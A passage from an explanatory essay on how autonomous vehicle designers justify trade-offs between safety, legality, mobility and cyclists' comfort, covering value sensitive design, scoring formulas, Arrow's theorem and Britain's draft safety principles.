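In the task, a car is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph limit, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. The groups received California's crosswalk law and graphs of stopping distances and injuries. If the car is driving at the limit and responds in 0.3 seconds, it has to brake at about 2.3 m/s² to stop before the crosswalk, so braking at 2 m/s² would not quite be enough. If the car always slows in this situation, 80% of the time it will slow for a pedestrian who does not step out.

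The groups first spent 15 minutes on the problem without guidance. They then tried to list at least 20 stakeholders and chose three to five to study. They wrote down those stakeholders' goals and values and completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". One example was the conflict between the pedestrian's mobility and the passenger's. Finally, they tried to resolve a conflict by removing it, finding a compromise or choosing one side, and sketched a solution.

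The stakeholder lists were much longer than those from the unguided exercise. In the discussion afterwards, participants said they had noticed people they would otherwise have overlooked, that talking across professions helped, and that they could use parts of the procedure at work. Some found it hard to say what a stakeholder's values were. Others worried about their own biases and wanted a logical way to narrow the list. Millar and colleagues had deliberately left the choice of stakeholders open, so that participants would look beyond the obvious ones and practise making uncomfortable decisions.

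A longer list is useful because it includes people the team might otherwise forget to protect. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers who interviewed the participants had also designed and run the workshop. They didn't test whether the resulting designs would make vehicles drive better, or check whether participants kept using the exercise at work, where a manager might cut it to meet a deadline.

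### Designing around conflicts

In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) want developers to look for conflicts systematically. They think value sensitive design recognises that values clash but has no formal way to handle clashes that change with the situation. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) introduces their proposal with the example of a dog running into the road. The car can swerve towards oncoming traffic, hit the dog, or leave the road and risk hitting trees.

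The hidden crosswalk fits a formal definition of conflict drawn from game theory. Each road user has possible actions, ranked goals, and beliefs that may be wrong. A conflict arises when, given those beliefs, no strategy serves the goals better than all the alternatives.

| | Someone is crossing | Nobody is crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Endangers the pedestrian | Serves every value |
| Slow down | Protects the pedestrian and delays the passenger | Delays the passenger for nothing |

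Neither action is better in both columns, so the car faces a conflict. If nobody is crossing, the conflict comes only from the car's uncertainty, and a sensor on a lamp post could remove it. If someone is crossing, the car would stop if it had better information, but the passenger would still have to wait.

To find conflicts before the car is on the road, developers start with rough assumptions about what people value and build a simple model of how people interact with the car. They search the model for situations in which goals conflict, show these to stakeholders and revise the model. Cyclists might say, for example, that they dislike close passes because of spray from wet roads as well as the distance. The developers could then improve the car's ability to detect the problem, forbid close passes, or relax its travel-time goal. After launch, they can use complaints and driving logs to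 find conflicts that the model missed.

Rakow and colleagues also extend the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to operate safely. Their value-aligned operational design domain adds the goals that the car may trade off by itself, their order of priority, and the point at which it must hand the decision to someone else. In their example, a car on a highway may choose freely among saving time, cutting emissions and helping traffic flow. If it is at least 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer than planned, it asks the driver.

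For a crosswalk, such a domain might let the car weigh a gentler stop against a few seconds' delay, but never let it approach too fast to stop within the distance it can see. Handing the decision to a person would be much harder, because a car at 34 km/h covers 12 metres in about 1.3 seconds, which is too short for someone to understand the scene and reply. Rakow and colleagues require a fallback manoeuvre for when no answer comes in time. At a hidden crosswalk the car would nearly always need this fallback, so designers would have to set its priorities in advance.

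They leave open how often a car that follows moral and social goals can set them aside before it no longer counts as aligned with those values. One answer they consider is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A quota might work for emissions, which add up over a trip, but it would be absurd for crosswalks, because yielding to one pedestrian does not protect the next one.

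### Whose values, and how good is the evidence?

Value sensitive design does not determine which values are right. A survey may show that pedestrians want cars to slow down and passengers want to get home, but a team cannot calculate from those answers that the penalty should be 50 points for failing to yield and 5 for speeding.

In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) defend the method for self-driving cars. They accept that designers face "moral overload", in which people value both safety and efficiency but the two lead to incompatible requirements. In response, they propose that teams use prototypes and small deployments to find unwanted effects, then repeat the design process. They claim only that the method gives designers a strong enough foundation to begin.

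That modest claim seems right. Repeated prototyping is good at exposing mistakes that everyone recognises, like a car that gets stuck behind a parked vehicle. It helps much less when people disagree about whether the result is a mistake. Some will think 23 km/h is too slow at a hidden crosswalk and others will think it is too fast, and another prototype won't resolve that disagreement.

The designers also decide who counts as a stakeholder. For the driverless family car, the design team drew up the list alone. The list named developers, entrepreneurs and politicians separately but grouped other road users as "traffic participants". Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer said they would need outside advice before selling such a car. At the crosswalk, a blind pedestrian might need to hear the car slow down before it is safe to step out. If the controller waited for the pedestrian to move first, the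 car and the pedestrian would both keep waiting, or the car would drive on.

Defenders reply that the method helps teams notice such omissions. According to *About VSD*, the method separates designers' values from those of stakeholders and includes an exercise for identifying excluded stakeholders. Gammon and colleagues ask teams to add themselves and their own values to the list. These steps make bias easier to see, though a company can complete every exercise and still ignore what it learns. Friedman, the method's leading developer, writing with Harbers and colleagues (2021), lists accounting for power among the method's eight grand challenges, along with prioritising values and handling tensions between them.

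Evaluating the method is another of their eight challenges. In the driving studies, the evidence for using it on crosswalks is limited to simulations, a few runs with test cars and one workshop with 16 people. Rakow and colleagues propose a design but do not road-test it. On their page, the method's developers describe a commitment to "progress (not perfection)". That is a fair standard for a design method, but progress has to be measured against what engineers would have done without it. Researchers could give the same hidden crosswalk to two sets of teams, teach only one set the method, and have pedestrians and passengers judge the resulting cars without knowing which team built them.

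## What makes a trade-off justified

A design choice is justified if good reasons support it and its designers could honestly give those reasons to the people who bear the risk, delay or discomfort. If pedestrians and passengers tried two cars at the same hidden crosswalk and most preferred the slower one, the designers would still owe an explanation to everyone who thought the delay too long. It also matters who chose, because a company can have sensible reasons for a decision that someone else should have made.

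A trade-off isn't justified just because most people favor it. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes what people consider important from what they have reason to value. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that doesn't make discrimination valuable. Similarly, if most drivers want cars to pass cyclists closely, they can be wrong.

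Being legal is not enough to justify a choice either, since a pass that breaks no specific rule can still terrify a cyclist on an icy road. Being optimal is an even weaker justification, because it depends on the chosen weights. In the first worked example of a weighted score, lowering one weight from 7 to 5 made a different trajectory optimal, although nothing on the road had changed.

### Six ways to handle conflicting values

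Van de Poel sorts six strategies for handling conflicting values into four types. Designers can look for the best option by making the values comparable, using cost-benefit analysis, direct trade-offs or the maximin rule. They can also set a minimum for each value, redefine a value, or invent an option that avoids the conflict.

Suppose a car has caught up with a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. These figures are invented.

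| | Delay | Room for the cyclist | Crosses the line | Added risk of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 60 s | No pass | No | None |
| Pass closely | None | 0.5 m | No | 5 in 100 million |
| Pass wide | 5 s | 2 m | Yes | 1 in 100 million |

Cost-benefit analysis converts everything into money. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20 and preventing a death is worth $11.6 million, staying behind costs 33 cents, passing closely 58 cents and passing wide 14 cents, so the car should pass wide. These figures leave out the cost of breaking the law by passing wide. If that cost is more than 19 cents, the car should stay behind.

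Permission to cross a double yellow line has no market price, so an analyst would have to ask people how much they value obedience to the rule. Their answers depend on how the question is framed, because people usually offer less to keep something than they would demand as compensation for losing it. Asking cyclists what they would pay for two metres of room also assumes that the driver is entitled to that room.

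A direct trade-off doesn't put values in terms of money, but it still needs an exchange rate between them. In the earlier example of a van blocking the lane, the weights made crossing the line once equal to 27 seconds of delay. At that rate, ignoring the small risk, passing wide counts as 32 seconds of delay and staying behind as 60, so the car passes. The same rate may not apply in every situation. For example, an extra half metre of room matters far more to a cyclist who has half a metre than to one who has three metres.

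Maximin picks the option whose worst feature is least bad. Staying behind does worst on mobility, passing closely on safety, and passing wide on legality. The designer doesn't need an exchange rate between these values and only has to judge which of the three failings is mildest, but that still means comparing a level of lateness with a level of lawbreaking. The ranking also depends only on each option's worst feature. A wide pass that went a centimetre further over the line would rank below the original, however much safer it was, because legality is the worst feature of both.

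Minimum thresholds don't require designers to compare values. A designer might require at least 1.5 metres of room when passing, no crossing of solid lines and no more than two minutes of delay, in which case the vehicle can only stay behind. If the limit on delay were 30 seconds, no option would meet all three thresholds, and the designer would have to relax at least one. Thresholds are most convincing when they come from outside the design team, such as from a law on passing distances or a moral duty not to endanger people.

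Redefining a value can remove a conflict without sacrificing anything. In the 1990s, European refrigerator makers changed their definition of safety from a coolant that can't burn to a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which let them use flammable coolants that do less harm to the climate. For an autonomous taxi, mobility could mean arriving when the app promised, so the company could quote a longer journey on roads popular with cyclists. British law has redefined legality by letting drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less. But a new definition can also remove the conflict by giving up what mattered, such as one that counts a pass as safe if the car doesn't touch the bicycle.

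Innovation can ease conflicts between values by adding options. Dutch engineers once faced a choice between protecting people from floods and preserving the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary, so they built a barrier that stays open except in storms. A cycle lane would do something similar here. Routing software that avoids the road when many people cycle on it would too, and would be cheaper, but neither helps a car that is already behind a bicycle.

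The strategies work best together. Designers can first use thresholds to rule out options that nobody should have to accept, such as the close pass. They can then look for new options, and trade values against each other only among the options that remain. This limits the harm that weighting the values badly can do.

### Responding to people's reasons

Another approach, meaningful human control, starts from people instead of values. It is the idea that an automated system should stay answerable to human reasons even when nobody is steering it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, recommended the idea as a basis for policy on automated driving.

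Meaningful human control has two conditions. Tracking requires the car's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people it affects, including those outside the car. Tracing requires that some informed person can answer for what the car does. A car that drives slowly behind a cyclist for ten minutes rather than cross the centre line may fail the tracking condition if the passenger, the cyclist and the officials responsible for the line would all prefer it to pass.

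Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn tracking into a formula. Each trajectory gets a score from 0 to 1 for a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, averaged over the whole manoeuvre:

total = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1, and B is a penalty for unequal weights. The individual scores start at 1 and decline as follows:

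- The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line).
- Once the driver's patience with following closely runs out, the driver's score is e^(−0.2 × further seconds).
- The cyclist's score falls at the same rate with each metre that the car is too close and each second that it follows too long.

They tested the formula on a simulated road 7 metres wide, with a 30 km/h limit, no oncoming traffic and a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. When each person's weight was one third, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more on the policymaker favoured staying behind.

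Small changes in the weights could switch the choice. Suppose staying behind scores 1.0 for the policymaker, 0.4 for the driver and 0.6 for the cyclist, and passing scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, passing scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.67. If the policymaker's weight rises and the other two share the rest equally, the car switches from passing to staying behind once the policymaker's weight exceeds 0.5.

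The penalty B is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. With three people, it is

B = (1 − r / 0.577) × 3 × smallest weight

where r is the root-mean-square difference between the weights and one third. Equal weights give a B of 1. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487, which is the result without the division by 0.577. More importantly, B is the same for every trajectory, so it can't change which one wins. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, which makes every trajectory score zero. A cyclist with a weight of 0.001 would pass this test and have practically no influence.

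Oddly, the formula that gives the cyclist equal weight chooses the pass that leaves the cyclist the least room. This may be partly because it averages scores over time. If the cyclist's score drops to 0.2 for two seconds of a 20-second manoeuvre and is otherwise perfect, the average is still 0.92. The scenario also makes waiting look unusually bad, since covering 100 metres at 5 km/h takes 72 seconds.

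The other 2025 model by Suryana and colleagues, in which the car replans and passes the cyclist, uses nearly the same scores differently. A supervisor checks them throughout the drive and tells the planner to look for a new trajectory when any of them falls below 0.7:

replan if min(policymaker, driver, cyclist) < 0.7

The driver's score crosses that threshold after about 11.8 seconds of close following. The planner can then temporarily lower its penalty for entering the oncoming lane. In the simulation, this allowed the car to pass.

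The thresholds have some strange consequences. A car driving down the middle of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane would score 0.705 with the policymaker, so it would never trigger a legal objection from the supervisor. The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, which no car can avoid while passing on a 7-metre road. If the car dropped back to 13 metres behind the bicycle, the driver would be just as late, but all three scores would be perfect because the driver's impatience counts only within 12 metres.

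### Do the scores justify the choice?

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger "does not resolve value conflicts", and the paper on scoring trajectories leaves open which weights are right. The models still use weights, but mostly apply them to people instead of quantities such as delay and jerk. Choosing the constants also involves value judgements. Because both curves use 0.2, one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as one second of impatience lowers the driver's.

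The models also treat any dissatisfaction as a reason, although a driver's impatience is a much weaker claim than a cyclist's interest in not being hit. Oncoming drivers, whom the double yellow line protects, have no score of their own. The policymaker represents them, but the policymaker's score depends only on how far the car crosses the line, not on whether anyone is coming.

Still, it is an improvement to weight people's concerns instead of technical measures. A cyclist who can't judge a weight on time to collision can ask why the driver's hurry counts as much as the cyclist's safety. People can argue about these scores, and a trade-off has to be justified through that argument.

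### Who may decide

Manufacturers know most about what their cars can do, but they also profit from faster trips. Passengers can't accept a risk on a cyclist's behalf. There is therefore a strong case for giving public authorities control over choices that affect people outside the car.

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that authorities need to be able to see the engineering trade-offs. Their example is the time a car spends reconciling its sensors. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does, and waiting for them to agree makes the car's perception more accurate but delays its decision. At 30 mph, the car travels another 2.7 metres during an extra 0.2 seconds of checking. This technical choice therefore affects how much risk pedestrians bear.

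In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls. Cooper and Levy point out that carmakers have abused this arrangement. General Motors concealed a defective ignition switch for ten years, and at least 124 people died. Cooper and Levy want tools that let officials assess such trade-offs before cars go on sale, and records that let investigators tell a deliberate compromise from a software bug after a crash. They argue that policymakers should be able to handle these trade-offs, since they already handle comparable ones in public health.

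Much of what matters is how the car behaves, such as how close it passes and how long it waits before crossing a line. A company can publish this without handing its code to rivals, which it can reasonably object to doing. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could also work backwards from the trajectory a car chose to the weights that would explain it. One choice reveals little about the weights, since in the example above any policymaker's weight below one half leads to the same pass. A regulator would need many test cases, chosen close to the point where the decision should change.

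Disclosing a bad trade-off doesn't justify it. A company could publish a passing distance of half a metre and keep using it, so someone must also have the power to make the company change it.

### Britain's draft principles

Britain is trying to decide publicly what counts as safe enough. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a Statement of Safety Principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on June 17, contains a draft with ten principles, including that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law, respond early to hazards, behave predictably, and interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.

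The Act makes the careful and competent human driver the minimum standard, and the draft sets no higher one. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured that standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. The department argues that a higher standard has no agreed definition, would depart from planned international rules, and would delay cars that could prevent crashes.

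It also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to prove that they have met it. This objection is fair for crash statistics but much weaker for driving behaviour, since a regulator can specify how many metres a car must leave when it passes a bicycle without any crash data.

The draft doesn't rank its principles or explain what a car should do when they conflict. If a car is behind a cyclist riding at 12 mph, too fast for the British exception, the first principle favours waiting. Following closely may breach the requirement to be considerate around cyclists, but the car can satisfy both principles by dropping back. The only remaining conflict is with mobility, which none of the ten principles covers. That is understandable in a statement about safety, but the planner then needs another way to account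 for the passenger's delay and the queue behind the car.

In local government, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London, including congestion, accessibility and road danger.

The draft also leaves out explainability, which the department wants to cover elsewhere in the rules. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a trade body's response, supports specifying behaviours rather than numbers but asks for a public map of where the wider framework handles each omitted concern. The map would help. Without a duty to explain a car's choices, a cyclist it frightened would struggle to find out whether it had malfunctioned or done what its makers intended.

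The consultation was due to close on September 9, 2026, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, and it can't take effect without Parliament's approval.

The Department for Transport also commissioned workshops with members of the public for *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants in six workshops moderately supported the careful-and-competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They often found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. Participants in similar workshops could hear from cyclists and from the drivers queuing behind them, then say how long a car should wait behind a cyclist.

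### Can the values be compared at all?

Justifying a trade-off this way assumes that someone can sensibly weigh a cyclist's peace of mind against a minute of other people's time. Critics argue that the two have no common unit, so any exchange rate between them is arbitrary.

The problem remains even if designers rank the options on each value instead of setting exchange rates between values. These rankings are plausible if a close pass stays within the line but leaves less room than the law calls for, and if the cyclist would rather have a car stay behind than pass closely.

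| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Stay behind | Pass closely | Pass wide |
| Mobility | Pass closely | Pass wide | Stay behind |
| Cyclist's comfort | Pass wide | Stay behind | Pass closely |

Two of the three values favour staying behind over passing closely, two favour passing closely over passing wide, and two favour passing wide over staying behind. Counting the values on each side therefore produces a cycle, so it cannot rank the three options.

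In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options, using only the rankings, can meet five modest conditions at once. The method must accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimity, compare two options without regard to a third, and not let any single ranking determine the result. Arrow was writing about voters, but the proof also applies when the rankings come from values such as safety and comfort. Weighted sums avoid the problem by assuming that the sizes of gains and losses can be compared across values. Priority orders avoid it by giving up the last condition and letting the top value's ranking determine the result.

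The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. If staying behind and passing wide were exactly equal, shortening the wait by one second would make staying behind the better choice. But most people would find the choice just as hard, so the options were probably never equal. On Chang's account, reasons can't settle a choice between options that are on a par, so whoever decides has to commit to one and stand by it.

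Parity doesn't make every choice arbitrary. Almost everyone would agree that a car should wait two seconds to avoid a close pass, and that it shouldn't follow a bicycle for an hour beside an empty lane. In the harder cases between these, a calculation to two decimal places gives a false impression of precision, and who decides matters most. If several answers are reasonable, a company has no special claim to choose among them for everyone else on the street.

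### Majorities and the people at risk

Letting the public decide brings back the problem of drivers outvoting cyclists. Suppose a new fleet would reduce a city's yearly injuries from 1,000 to 700 among people in cars but raise them from 100 to 110 among cyclists. Total injuries would fall by 290, and a majority might approve.

The British draft addresses this with a principle that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording leaves it unclear whether ten more injured cyclists would be disproportionate. Elsewhere in the consultation, the Department for Transport takes the stricter view that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The stricter wording would protect cyclists better and should be in the principle itself.

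In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their firm's similar criticisms. The firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk instead of merely seeking to, and considers the instruction to "be considerate around" vulnerable people weaker than the standard it is meant to express.

Negotiation between the groups is only a partial remedy. Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised ones. A better method is to normally exclude features that even a small group strongly opposes. Close passes would be an obvious candidate. If every group could veto every feature, nothing could be built, so vetoes should cover serious risks and not annoyances such as a driver's dislike of waiting.

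People may also agree on a rule for different reasons. A cyclist might want cars to keep their distance because close following is frightening, a passenger because keeping back makes the ride smoother, and an insurer because it prevents claims. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. Such a consensus is easier to reach on a following distance than on the relative importance of safety and time.

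### Different roads, different customs

If a trade-off's justification depends on the people it affects, the right behaviour may differ between Delft, where cyclists are common, and a town where drivers rarely meet one. Some respondents will feel that a single standard is being imposed on them, while others will think local standards excuse dangerous driving.

Whether following a local driving custom is justified depends on what the custom does. A convention about who goes first at a narrow bridge is justified because other road users rely on it, and a car that ignores it confuses them. A local habit of passing cyclists very closely lacks this justification because it doesn't help anyone coordinate, and being common doesn't make it less dangerous to the cyclist.

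The tenth British principle makes a similar distinction. Designers should take account of the territory where a vehicle will operate, and any data from human drivers should come from comparable places. Those drivers must also be sober, attentive and law-abiding. A car could therefore learn from careful drivers in Leeds how people there signal that they are giving way, without copying the speeds of local drivers who break the limit.
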